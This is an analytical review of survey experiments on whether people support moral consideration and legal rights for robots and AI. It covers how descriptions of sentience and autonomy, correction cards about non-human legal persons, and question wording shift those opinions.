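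People made a similar inference from sentience. In experiment 2, they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy, although the description covered only its senses and feelings.

In experiment 4, moral treatment was lowest after people read about a Corion with neither sentience nor autonomy. Either quality raised it, but having both raised it no more than having one. In experiment 3, by contrast, adding sentience to an autonomous Corion did help, though adding autonomy to a sentient one did not. How much a quality matters therefore seems to depend on what else people believe about the machine. If they already think it has feelings, they may not care much more about it when they learn that it also chooses its own goals.

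### Choosing between machines

Machines differ in many more ways than autonomy and sentience. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared eleven features in a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which parts of a product attract buyers. Participants choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. Researchers can use many thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature matters, so participants don't have to explain their reasons.

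The 1,163 US participants, also from Prolific, each compared 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person saw only seven of the eleven features, to keep the task manageable.

In the paper's example, both beings are highly autonomous and somewhat intelligent. One is very cooperative, has a fairly complex program and a robot-like body, makes no moral judgments, and is the subject of scientific experiments. The other is somewhat cooperative, has a program that is not complex and a human-like body, acts to some extent on moral judgments, and exists to provide companionship.

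The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that participants chose a being, averaged over the other features it might have. Unless the table gives another comparison, the change is from having the feature "not at all" to having it "to a great extent".

| Feature | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
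| Recognises emotions in others | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | +10.6 |
| Has a complex program | +9.1 |
| Highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | +6.6 |

Participants were also 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being that existed for business, entertainment or experiments than one that existed for companionship.

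By the same estimates, the companion in the example gains about 11 points for its moral judgment, 9 for its body and 8 for its purpose, and loses about 8 for being less cooperative and 5 or 6 for its simpler program. If these effects add up, about 66% of people would say harming the companion was worse.

Moral judgment and emotional expression had the strongest effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Complexity had the weakest effect of the features with a full scale. The effect of intelligence can't be compared with the others because the researchers thought every being needed some intelligence, so they never described one as having none.

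Autonomy was among the weaker features, which fits its small effect in the 2020 experiment. Ladak and colleagues left sentience off the list and described behaviour instead, such as expressing emotions, because some people think that an AI could never feel anything. Participants could still infer feelings from the behaviour, so the strong effect of emotional expression is compatible with the Corion results but does not confirm them.

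Two things may explain why a human-like body had a large effect in the conjoint experiment, when people in the 2020 study answered much the same way about robots and AI programs. First, a robot can be an industrial arm or a vacuum cleaner, and in the conjoint experiment a robot-like body added less than half as much as a human-like one. Second, participants in 2020 saw only one of the two words, whereas the conjoint experiment showed different bodies side by side. People are more likely to notice a difference, and to feel that it ought to matter, when they see both options together.

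A forced choice can't show how many people care about AI at all, because someone who thinks it is fine to smash any machine still has to pick one of the two. The percentages therefore rank the features but don't measure how strongly people would object to harming even the most favoured being.

### Sympathy and fear

Describing a machine as autonomous makes people somewhat more willing to treat it well, but also makes it seem more threatening. Autonomy raised both moral treatment and perceived harm in all three Corion experiments that varied it. In a 2017 experiment by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, cited by Pauketat and colleagues, people who read about autonomous robots felt more threat to their safety, resources and human uniqueness, and were more inclined to support halting robotics research.

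Describing a machine as having its own goals could have both effects. People can frustrate those goals, which is a reason to consider the machine's interests, but the goals can also conflict with ours.

Sentience causes less of a conflict. It raised perceived harm in experiment 2, but not in experiments 3 and 4, where participants also read whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in experiment 2 found the sentient Corion threatening because they assumed it was also autonomous. This fits the ratings, but the researchers also note that experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, when news about AI had changed. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which most of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it. But those respondents compared the two directly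 and weren't told whether the AI could act on its own.

More fear did not lead to more support for bans. Autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans in any experiment. Sentience raised support in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and left it unchanged in experiment 4, so there is no good reason to expect sentience to affect it in either direction.

Ladak and colleagues think fear explains their results too. They argue that people see AI as a threat and so care about it only if it seems to mean well. Four of the five strongest features would help an AI get on well with humans: moral judgment, cooperation, expressing emotions and recognising emotions.

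But the same features also make a machine more like a human, and people may favour whatever resembles them. The second most plausible sign of this is the effect of a human-like body, which does not show good intentions. When the researchers asked 20 further participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked beings whose features made them seem more human. The conjoint experiment did not measure fear, so it cannot separate the effect of resemblance from that of fear. Testing a description of a very human-like but hostile AI would help, because resemblance should raise concern for the AI and fear should lower that concern.

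Supporters of electronic personhood have to emphasise how independently robots act, which may also frighten people. In the 2020 experiment, mentioning full autonomy still increased support slightly, so any loss of support from fear did not outweigh the gain. But Lima and colleagues did not measure fear, and two words are unlikely to frighten people as much as a story about a machine that ignores its instructions.

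### From moral consideration to legal rights

Much of this research concerns moral consideration rather than legal rights. The literature review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* lists many earlier experiments on whether people feel empathy for robots or object when someone harms or insults them. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their question about harm does not cover whether people attribute rights to the machine. Pauketat and colleagues asked about respect and fairness, but none of the four outcomes in the table was support for a legal right.

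A description that makes people care more about a machine may not make them more willing to give it rights. Earlier experiments had found more moral consideration for AI that could feel, but *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* treats the effect on support for rights as unsettled. This caution is reasonable, since participants in the 2020 experiment objected to cruelty more readily than they supported a right against it.

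The assumption is more plausible for some rights than for others. Believing that a machine can suffer is a fairly natural reason to protect it from cruelty, but not to let it own property. Belief in a machine's autonomy seems more relevant to contracts and lawsuits. The 2020 results support this idea a little, since the reported effects of autonomy included one on views about lawsuits but none on views about protection from cruelty. They cannot show how belief in a machine's capacity to suffer affects support, because Lima and colleagues never described a machine as sentient.

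The 2024 survey comes closer to testing sentience. About twice as many members of the public supported protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience as supported it for AI without. That difference is larger than the modest shifts in the Corion experiments would suggest. But someone could support protecting an AI's welfare without supporting any legal right for it. The questions also named subjective experience as the difference between the two kinds of AI, which may have led people to treat it as important.

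In *Earning Their Rights!*, Schenk and Müller (2025) used a convenience sample and a large random sample to study which properties and social effects of AI affect whether people think it deserves moral rights. Moral rights are closer to legal rights than respect or empathy are, but courts do not enforce them.

The 2020 experiment is therefore still the most direct evidence here on how a machine's description changes support for specific legal rights, and its effects were small. The later experiments make it likely that a fuller description, especially of a machine with feelings, would have a larger effect on support for protection. They give much less reason to expect a larger effect on support for the rights to own property, make contracts or vote.

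## What happens when people learn that non-humans already hold legal rights

People may also change their answers when they learn something about the law, even if the description of the machine stays the same. Someone might reject rights for robots because they believe that only humans can hold rights. In the 2020 experiment, Lima and colleagues tested whether correcting this belief would raise support. Support rose, most of all among people who read about companies and other non-humans that already hold rights. However, the average participant still opposed every right they had opposed at the start. Every participant read some kind of correction, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison, and part of the rise may have had nothing to do with what people learned.

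### The mistaken beliefs and the four sets of cards

Lima and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the belief that an entity must be human to hold legal rights. They also targeted the related beliefs that scholars agree on what qualifies an entity for legal personhood and that all humans have always had the same rights. They drew on the legal scholar Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, who emphasises how flexible legal personhood is, and on Jacob Turner, who has suggested that future societies may change their minds about robots as past societies did about animals and other humans.

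The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four sets of cards to read. Each set had six to nine illustrated cards with references, and participants had to spend at least four seconds on each card. They then answered a question about the main point, and anyone who got it wrong had to reread the cards. Participants spent about 98 seconds on the cards on average, and the fastest spent 27.

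| Set of cards | What participants read | People | Mean change (points) | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human examples | Companies, the Whanganui River and other non-humans hold legal rights | 306 | +0.408 | 0.440 |
| Direct statement | Legal personhood is not only for humans | 296 | about +0.27 | 0.278 |
| Scholars' disagreement | Scholars have proposed different requirements for personhood and have not agreed on any | 286 | +0.135 | 0.143 |
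| Human examples | Women and slaves once lacked rights that others had, and children still do | 382 | +0.128 | 0.127 |

The changes are averages over all eleven rights, on the scale from −2 to +2. The 0.27 for the direct statement is an estimate from the other published means.

The human examples had less than a third of the effect of the non-human ones. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants did not connect the past treatment of women and slaves with the present position of machines. The human examples also do not correct the main mistaken belief, that only humans can have rights, since someone can still believe this while knowing that the law once denied women the vote.

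### How far opinion moved on each right

The next table combines all four sets of cards.

| Right | Mean change | Mean rating after the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | +0.038 (not significant) | +0.209 |
| Freedom of speech | +0.212 | −0.180 |
| Copyright | +0.139 | −0.253 |
| Privacy | +0.169 | −0.408 |
| Pay for work | +0.293 | −0.508 |
| Nationality | +0.294 | −0.513 |
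| Choosing an occupation | +0.197 | −0.543 |
| Suing and being sued | +0.283 | −0.548 |
| Entering contracts | +0.292 | −0.566 |
| Holding assets | +0.322 | −0.658 |
| Life | +0.296 | −0.668 |

Average opinion did not shift from opposition to support for any right, even among people who read the most effective cards. Copyright came closest, at −0.026 after the non-human examples. Freedom of speech got no higher than −0.092 with any set of cards. Many of the other changes were from fairly firm to milder opposition.

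The biggest single changes came from the non-human examples. The right to sue and be sued started at an average of −0.83 across all participants. People who read the non-human cards, which mentioned that companies can sue and be sued, raised their rating of this right by 0.598 points. If this group started at the overall average, it finished at about −0.23, much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat disagree". The published averages imply that people who read any of the other cards raised their rating of it by only about 0.18 points.

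After people saw the non-human examples, support for the right to make contracts rose by 0.582 and support for the right to hold assets rose by 0.546. Companies are well known to hold all three of the rights that moved most, and Lima and colleagues think the cards' explicit mention of suing and contracts contributed to the large changes. It may also have helped that support for all three started low, which left room to rise. But support for the right to life started almost as low as support for the right to hold assets and was not among the three that moved most, so low starting points cannot be the whole explanation.

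Support for the right against cruel treatment hardly changed, whichever cards people read. Lima and colleagues suggest that support was already positive and so had little room to rise. This is not very convincing, because the mean of 0.171 is more than 1.8 points below the top of the scale. Their explanation would make sense only if many people had already chosen "strongly agree", which the mean cannot show. A simpler explanation is that the cards were irrelevant to this right. People can decide whether it is wrong to kick a robot without knowing that a company can sue. Companies are also a poor precedent for protection from cruelty, since it is hard to be cruel to one. Cards about animal cruelty laws would have been a better test.

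The changes in points are easier to compare than the effect sizes. After the non-human examples, the average rating for the right to sue rose by 0.598 points and the average across all eleven rights rose by 0.408, yet the two effect sizes are almost identical (0.439 and 0.440). An effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, and a person's average over eleven ratings varies less between people than a single rating does, so the smaller change was divided by a smaller number.

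Women seem to have changed their views slightly more than men, by 0.082 points. People with a better opinion of robots in general also seem to have changed more. This may mean that the cards worked best on people who were already sympathetic, but the questions about general attitudes came at the end of the survey, so the cards may have influenced those answers too.

### Why the measured rise may be too large

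Lima and colleagues compared people's ratings before and after they read the cards. The whole rise can be credited to the cards only if people would have given the same ratings twice without reading anything in between. The researchers did not include a group that read about something unrelated, which would have let them check this.

One possible problem is a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect. Participants could easily have guessed the purpose of this experiment, since they rated the same rights before and after reading cards that made legal personhood seem flexible. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cards were "somewhat one-sided" in favour of rights. A participant who wanted to be helpful could have raised every rating by a step.

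The researchers think this problem was minimal, but neither of their reasons is persuasive. The first is that participants spent long enough on the cards to digest them, but people who read the cards carefully are more likely to work out what the researchers have in mind. The second is that the changes were consistently positive, whereas a demand effect would supposedly have pushed different rights in different directions. But if participants think the researchers want more support for robot rights, they will raise their ratings for every right, so a demand effect would also produce consistently positive changes.

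The changes would also have been mostly positive if people had drifted towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because they were tired or less sure of their answers. Ten of the eleven rights started below zero, and most moved about a third of the way towards zero. Drift alone should have slightly lowered support for protection from cruelty, which started above zero, but support rose slightly. This is some evidence that drift isn't the full explanation, but it isn't strong because the expected fall was small.

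*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results on demand effects from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the expected result. On average, these cues moved answers in the expected direction by g = 0.21, which is more than the effect of the human examples or of the scholars' disagreement, and about half the effect of the non-human examples. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.46 to 0.89. Unlike the participants in those studies, the 2020 participants had to guess the purpose for themselves.

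*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) gives more reason for optimism. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants, many of them from Mechanical Turk. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find made no detectable difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently move their responses toward it.

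These findings apply only partly to the 2020 experiment. Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants in online experiments usually struggle to guess the purpose because each sees only one version of the material. But in the 2020 experiment, everyone answered the same questions before and after reading something obviously related to those questions.

Repetition alone can also make people believe a claim more. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 388 and 532 Americans rated how far they believed 21 false claims, such as that Marmite is mostly made of meat. People who received no correction believed the claims slightly more when they saw them again three weeks later (d = 0.22 and 0.25). Psychologists call this tendency to find familiar statements truer the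 illusory truth effect. Nobody knows whether repetition also increases support for statements about what robots *should* be allowed to do. If it does, even a small increase could account for the entire apparent effect of the two weakest sets of cards.

### The opponents who ended up in favour

Lima and colleagues also report that 16.61% of the people who initially opposed rights for machines ended up with scores above zero. Some of them probably moved above zero by chance rather than because the cards persuaded them.

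Suppose someone is neutral about robot rights, but her answers vary a little each time. Her first average might be −0.1, which would class her as an opponent, and her second could easily be +0.1, which would class her as a convert even though her opinion hasn't changed. When researchers select people for their low first scores, some of those scores are low by chance, so the group's second scores tend to be higher, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

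Changes in question wording made each person's answers less stable. The survey drew the phrasing of each right again for the second round, so people often rated a different sentence, and phrasing affected support for many of the rights. Over hundreds of people, these switches roughly cancel out, so they cannot explain a rise in the overall mean.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the overall rise either, because across all participants, first answers that were too low by chance and those that were too high balance out. Regression to the mean matters only when researchers select people by their first answers, as they must to count converts.

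The experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues show how much individual answers can change without any correction. In the first experiment, 24% of participants who saw no correction raised their belief in a typical false claim by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about 13% of those who had read a correction. A researcher who looked only at the corrected group might have mistakenly concluded that corrections backfire on one person in eight. Corrections also seemed to backfire most often for the claims that people rated least consistently.

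Chance probably produced fewer of the 2020 crossings than those figures suggest. Only minutes passed between ratings in 2020, so people could partly remember their earlier answers, whereas three weeks passed in those experiments. Averaging over several rights also removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

The average participant's support rose by about 0.23 points over all eleven rights. By a rough calculation, if everyone had risen by exactly that much and people's averages followed a bell curve, about 11% of the initial opponents would have crossed zero. The remaining five or six percentage points must come from differences in how much people changed. Some of those differences will be real, because the cards persuaded some people more than others, and some will be noise. It would help to know how many initial supporters ended up below zero, but Lima and colleagues do not report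 this.

### Comparing the sets of cards with each other

A better way to use the same data is to compare how much each group's ratings changed. The researchers assigned the cards at random, so the four groups should have been similar before they read anything. All four rated the rights twice, saw the same mixture of phrasings and could tell that the study was about robot rights. Repetition, tiredness or a general wish to please should therefore have affected them all in the same way. If one group changed more than another, the likely reason is what its members read.

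Scores rose by 0.408 points among people who read the non-human examples and by 0.128 among those who read the human examples. The difference of 0.28 points, an effect size of roughly 0.3, is too large to attribute to chance with more than 300 people in each group. It is the experiment's best estimate of how much learning about non-human rights-holders changes opinion, and it is about two-thirds of the headline figure.

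The true effect could be larger than 0.28, because subtracting the whole effect of the human examples takes away too much if those examples persuaded some people. It could be smaller if the examples put people off, for instance because they disliked seeing robots discussed alongside slaves. The results do not suggest that this happened on a large scale, since information about the scholars' disagreement produced almost the same small rise without any such comparison.

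The groups ranged from 286 to 382 people, which complicates the findings. If each participant had an equal chance of getting each set, groups this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The software may not have given the sets equal chances. Some of the comprehension questions may also have been harder than others, and the researchers removed anyone who failed more than once. The non-human group may then have lost more of its careless readers than the human group did, and the people who remained would be easier to persuade because they had paid attention.

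Careless readers are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. The human group had 76 more people than the non-human group. Even if 76 people in the human group were careless readers who had not changed their answers, leaving them out would raise that group's mean change only from 0.128 to 0.16.

The non-human examples may also have made the study's purpose more obvious. Someone who has just read that a company can sue, and is then asked whether a robot should be able to, can easily guess what the researchers might be hoping for. Mummolo and Peterson's findings are more reassuring here, because Mummolo and Peterson also compared people who had read different things, and telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results of those comparisons.

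The pattern across rights is also evidence that the effect is real. Compared with the other sets of cards, the non-human examples raised support by about 0.42 points for suing and about 0.38 for contracts, both of which the cards had mentioned, but by only about 0.23 for all the rights together. If people had just been trying to please the researchers, they would have raised their support more evenly, although they might also have concentrated on the rights they had just read about.

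### Did the cards correct a fact or make an argument?

Lima and colleagues describe their cards as clearing up misconceptions. The belief that non-humans cannot hold legal rights is a misconception. But participants rated whether robots *should* have rights, and the fact that companies have rights does not settle that question.

Imagine two people who oppose letting robots own property. One thinks the law allows only humans to own things, so learning that companies can own property removes her objection, and she may reasonably change her mind. The other already knows this about companies but is afraid of machines that can build up wealth, so the cards give him no new information. If he changes his answer anyway, it must be because the example made the idea seem more normal or suggested the argument that robots should have this right because companies have it without being human.

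Some people argue for robot rights by analogy with non-humans that already hold legal rights. Robohub's *If courts are going to treat corporations like humans* (2014), which introduces an article from Slate, says that American law first made companies legal persons so that banks, insurers, and water and transport companies could provide essential services. The author thinks the same reasoning is sound for robots, but accepts that the law has gone too far in treating companies as people.

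The analogy depends on companies and robots being similar, which the signatories of the 2018 open letter disputed. Someone who dislikes what companies have done with their rights might also see the analogy as a reason not to give rights to robots. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), an article about the philosopher Lisa Siraganian's book *The Problem of Personhood*, lists recent attempts to give legal personhood to whales, the Colorado River and human zygotes. Its author agrees with the designers of the cards that non-humans can be legal persons, but sees these attempts as a sign of confusion because groups with very different politics have seized on the same solution.

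Opinions about companies can change too. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes five studies by Strohminger and Jordan, with thousands of online participants, on how much people see companies as human. Some companies seem more human than others, depending on how they behave and how people talk about them. The researchers found that how human a company seems affects how much people trust it, and they link it to support for the company's legal rights. A card about a friendly family business might therefore persuade more people to support robot rights than a card about an oil company would, even though both would teach the same legal fact.

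Legal academics are a useful comparison because they already know that companies hold rights. In the survey on standing for sentient AI, only a minority of law professors saw a legal basis for it, and *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports that the professors also favoured legal protection for such AI less than for animals or the environment. People can evidently know the law well and still oppose rights for machines. However, law professors differ from the public in many other ways, so their views do not show what the public would think if it knew more law.

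The direct statement and the non-human examples both corrected the belief that only humans can have rights, but the examples raised support by about 0.14 points more. If learning that non-humans can have rights were all that mattered, the two should have worked about equally well. The results fit two explanations. Concrete cases may have made the fact easier to believe or remember, or the examples may also have provided an argument by analogy that the bare statement lacked.

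Lima and colleagues could have learned more by asking people at the start whether only humans can hold legal rights. If the cards work by correcting the mistaken belief that only humans can, they should mainly change the views of people who hold it and hardly affect people who already know that companies have legal rights. If both groups change equally, the cards must work in some other way. The comprehension question came after the cards and showed only that participants had understood them, so it is unknown how many held the mistaken belief to begin with.

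### Whether corrections change attitudes

Researchers have studied corrections much more in politics, health and science than in debates about robots. They generally find that corrections make people's beliefs more accurate, but they disagree about how well corrections work. For example, the research-methods blog Data Colada objected that a meta-analysis of corrections to scientific misinformation averaged how far people gave up a false belief with how far they kept it, so the two effects partly cancelled out. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) argues that combining different measures is the purpose of a meta-analysis, and notes that the dataset kept the two effects separate, so critics could analyse each one. The objection seems fair if the question is simply whether corrections work, because the average is hard to interpret.

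Changing attitudes is harder than changing beliefs. *Is Resistance Futile*, a review of research on political knowledge, finds limited evidence that more accurate beliefs lead people to change their preferences or behaviour. In an Australian experiment in *Does truth matter to voters?*, participants learned which statements by two party leaders were true and which were false, and adjusted their beliefs accordingly. Their support for a leader fell when they saw four false statements for every true one, but not when they saw equal numbers of each.

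By this standard, a 0.28-point change in opinion after a minute and a half of reading is a fairly good result. One plausible reason is that most participants had probably never thought about whether a robot should be able to sue, so they had no firm opinion to defend, whereas voters usually have many reasons for supporting a politician. Another is that the fact was closely connected to the question, since "only humans have rights" is a direct reason for saying no. But if the cards also worked as an argument, the result is weaker evidence of how well a correction alone can change attitudes.

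### How long the effect might last

Participants rated the rights again within minutes of reading the cards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. Studies of other corrections suggest that much of it might fade. *Processing political misinformation* reports an experiment on true and false political statements, some attributed to Donald Trump. Both Democrats and Republicans changed their beliefs substantially right after the corrections. Part of the change wore off within a week, but they still believed the false statements less than they had at first.

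*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports a faster decline. In two experiments with 6,983 participants in total, the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, although simple reminders made them last longer. By contrast, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that, after three weeks, people who had read corrections believed the false claims much less than uncorrected people had at their first rating (d = 1.18 and 1.16). Differences in the claims and corrections probably contributed to these different results. It may be easier to remember that Marmite is made from yeast than to remember a detail about a politician's record.

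All three studies measured beliefs about facts rather than attitudes to a policy. People may remember quite well that companies can own property, because the fact is simple and familiar. Their opinion of robot rights could still return to what it was once the example is no longer fresh, especially if they had no firm opinion before. The change in opinion could also outlast their memory of the cards. Nobody seems to have measured which happens.

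### The tests still missing

A short search found no replication by other researchers of the experiment with the four sets of cards, and no delayed follow-up, but it could have missed one. Lima and colleagues repeated the experiment with their matched sample of 164 people, but this does not confirm that the non-human examples work best, because they do not report how much each set of cards changed opinion in that sample. With only about 40 people per set, a gap of 0.28 points would also have been hard to distinguish from chance.

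*Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an experiment with a better design. Researchers questioned people before a correction, straight after it and a week later, and compared them with people who had received no correction. They measured each attitude with several questions because answers to a single question are often unreliable. The same design would show how much of the 2020 rise came from the cards and how much remained after a week.

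The study also lacks cards that lean the other way, and Lima and colleagues call for a test of opposing ideas, such as the threats that rights for machines might create. Such cards could include the facts that a company acts only through people, that opponents fear firms would use robots to escape liability, and that legal systems generally give machines no rights. These facts are as accurate as the statement that a New Zealand river is a legal person, but they would probably lower support. If they lowered it by as much as the original cards raised it, that would suggest that people have weak opinions on the subject and lean towards whatever they have just read.

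Lima and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that, since a short and simple set of cards had an effect, other information people encounter in real life might change opinion more, and that society could one day favour giving some rights to autonomous machines. That could happen, but the experiment tested only information that favoured one side, and people following a real debate would also hear from opponents.

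## How the wording of a proposal changes its reception

People given the same facts about a robot can answer differently when a survey words the proposal differently. In the 2020 experiment by Lima and colleagues, changing the wording of a single sentence shifted some ratings as much as the most effective set of cards did. By contrast, an experiment from 2026 found that describing AI in human-like language made little or no difference to people's views of it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2020 wordings often changed what people were agreeing to, while the 2026 descriptions kept the facts the same.

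### Three versions of each right

Lima and colleagues wrote three kinds of statement:

- *Indirect* statements make the machine the object of the sentence, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs".
- *Direct* statements make it the subject, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work".
- *Explicit* statements also use the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work".

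The survey assigned the versions at random, so comparisons between them avoid the main problems with the before-and-after changes. About 420 people rated each version in the first round.

The versions differ in where the machine appears in the sentence and whether they use the word "right". Direct and explicit statements differ only in the use of that word, but indirect and explicit statements differ in both ways. Lima and colleagues did not test an indirect statement that uses the word, and they suggest doing so in future work.

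### Which version people preferred

The table shows how wording affected support before and after people read the cards. Where one version differed from both others, the number is the smaller of the two gaps.

| Right | Effect of the wording | Gap before the cards (g) | Gap after the cards (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering contracts | Indirect highest | 0.462 | 0.164 |
| Choosing an occupation | Indirect highest | 0.360 | 0.105 |
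| Suing and being sued | Indirect above explicit | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Holding assets | Indirect highest | 0.157 | none reported |
| Copyright | Explicit highest | 0.184 | none reported |
| Pay for work | Explicit highest | 0.075 | none reported |
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | Explicit lowest | 0.389 | 0.177 |
| Freedom of speech | Explicit lowest | 0.184 | none reported |
| Privacy | Explicit lowest | 0.182 | none reported |
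| Nationality | Explicit lowest | 0.065 | none reported |
| Life | Indirect lowest | 0.213 | none reported |

With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 0.13. The figures for pay and nationality are well below that, so the explicit version probably differed clearly from only one of the other two versions, and neither result is strong evidence.

Lima and colleagues conclude that indirect wording won more support for most of the rights. This is true compared with explicit wording, which won less support for eight of the eleven. But indirect wording won more support than both alternatives for at most four rights, and for one of those, suing, the published comparison is only with explicit wording. On cruelty, speech, privacy and nationality, indirect and direct wording both won more support than explicit wording, and the researchers report no difference between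 the two. For those rights, leaving out the word "right" seems to have been enough to raise support.

The largest effects are big by the standards of this research. The gap for contracts is 0.462, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That is more than four times the effect of calling the machine "fully autonomous", and slightly larger than the change in support for the same right among people who read about companies and other non-human rights-holders. By a rough calculation, the indirect version averaged about −0.5 and the other two about −1.1. Contracts would have ranked about fourth among the eleven rights if the survey had used only the indirect version, but near the bottom if it had used only one of the others.

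People still opposed every version of the proposal to let machines make contracts. But the ranking depends partly on the researchers' wording, so it may not show which rights the public would accept first.

### Opposing cruelty without supporting a right

Wording matters most for interpreting the one right that participants favoured, protection from cruel treatment. People rated the explicit version, "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment", at least 0.389 lower than either of the other two versions.

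This gap is enough to reverse the result. Judging by the published changes, ratings of this right had a standard deviation of about 1.36 points, so the gap was at least 0.53 points. Roughly equal numbers of people rated each version, and the average across all three was +0.171, so the explicit version must have averaged about −0.18 or lower and the other two about +0.35 or higher. Participants leaned towards protecting robots when the statement did not mention a right, and against it when the statement did. If the survey had used only explicit statements, the average participant would probably have opposed all eleven rights.

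This supports the researchers' conclusion that people object to the cruelty but not to the lack of a right. However, the survey included no statement between opposing cruelty and granting a right. One participant might think that cruelty to robots is wrong but that the law should not prohibit it, while another might want something like an animal cruelty law. Both could agree with a statement against cruelty and reject an explicit right, although only the second wants legislation. Adding a statement such as "The law should punish people who treat robots cruelly" would have distinguished between these views.

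Some of the drop may also come from the awkward phrase "the right against cruel punishment or treatment", because people answering quickly may mark down a sentence that sounds odd. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a point, but the experiment cannot rule it out, because it used only one explicit sentence for each right.

### Whether indirect wording sounds like a duty

Lima and colleagues suggest that an indirect statement makes people think of a new duty for existing legal persons rather than a right for a machine. People might accept a rule about their own behaviour more easily than a new kind of rights-holder.

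If this is correct, indirect wording should help most where the sentence clearly imposes a duty. It did help a lot with occupation, where the statement was "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work". But the statement that no one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs imposes a duty just as clearly, and it was the least popular version of the right to life. Indirect wording helped most with contracts, where the statement was "Valid contracts can have robots as parties", which doesn't clearly impose a duty on anyone. Neither does the indirect statement that robots can possess assets.

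More likely, the sentences often proposed different things. The statements about contracts and assets both use "can", so someone might agree that a contract *can* include a robot without thinking that it should. The indirect statement about lawsuits mentions suing robots "for injuries and damages", which offers humans a way to get compensation and so is more attractive than a bare right to sue and be sued.

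The right to life fits this explanation too. Taken literally, a rule that no one may turn off an AI program would forbid closing a chatbot or restarting a faulty machine. A general right to life sounds grander but leaves room for exceptions, as the human right to life does. Explicit wording had a clear advantage only for copyright, possibly because the phrase "the rights granted under copyright law" refers to an existing body of law in which the word "rights" is routine.

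These explanations were all proposed after the answers were known, and with eleven rights and three versions, it is easy to think of a reason for every result. Still, differences in meaning explain more of the table than duties do. They also make the participants look more sensible, because someone can consistently accept a sentence that bans cruelty and reject one that creates a right. If the two sentences meant the same thing, and people answered them differently, at least one answer would be a poor guide to what they think.

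### "Forbid" and "allow"

Survey researchers have long studied pairs of questions that look like exact opposites. In 1941 Donald Rugg asked one group of people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first group said the country should not allow such speeches, but 54% of the second said it should forbid them. Since not allowing something amounts to forbidding it, the choice of verb changed the result by 21 percentage points.

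According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attributes the gap between refusing to allow something and agreeing to forbid it to indifferent people, who say no to both questions because they do not want to endorse either a ban or permission.

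Imagine a woman who finds such speeches distasteful but harmless. If an interviewer asks whether the government should allow them, she says no, because a yes would sound like approval. If the interviewer instead asks whether the government should forbid them, the same opinion leads her to say no again, because a ban seems drastic.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether using "forbid" or "allow" in a question affects the attitude people retrieve or only how they turn it into an answer. The experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* support the second explanation, because people translated similar attitudes into answers differently depending on the verb. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, analysed how long people took to answer such questions about medical and ethical issues. They suggest that agreeing to a ban requires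 a stronger opinion, so people may look for an extra argument before saying yes.

The effect varies a lot between surveys. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis that found a large average gap between "forbid" and "allow", but with so much variation that some studies can be expected to show the reverse. With other pairs of opposites, researchers have more often found that people tend to agree with whatever the statement says. Kamoen and colleagues also ran twelve experiments in which Dutch speakers rated texts using thirteen pairs of adjectives, and found a consistent effect for only five pairs. For example, people rated a text as more personal when asked how *impersonal* it was, by an average of 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale.

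This research casts some doubt on the level of opposition measured in the 2020 experiment, because every statement in it favoured a right. Indifferent participants who were reluctant to endorse anything might have disagreed with every statement and been counted as opponents. They could have chosen "neither agree nor disagree", but some may not have. If participants instead tended to agree with whatever they read, the experiment would have overstated support.

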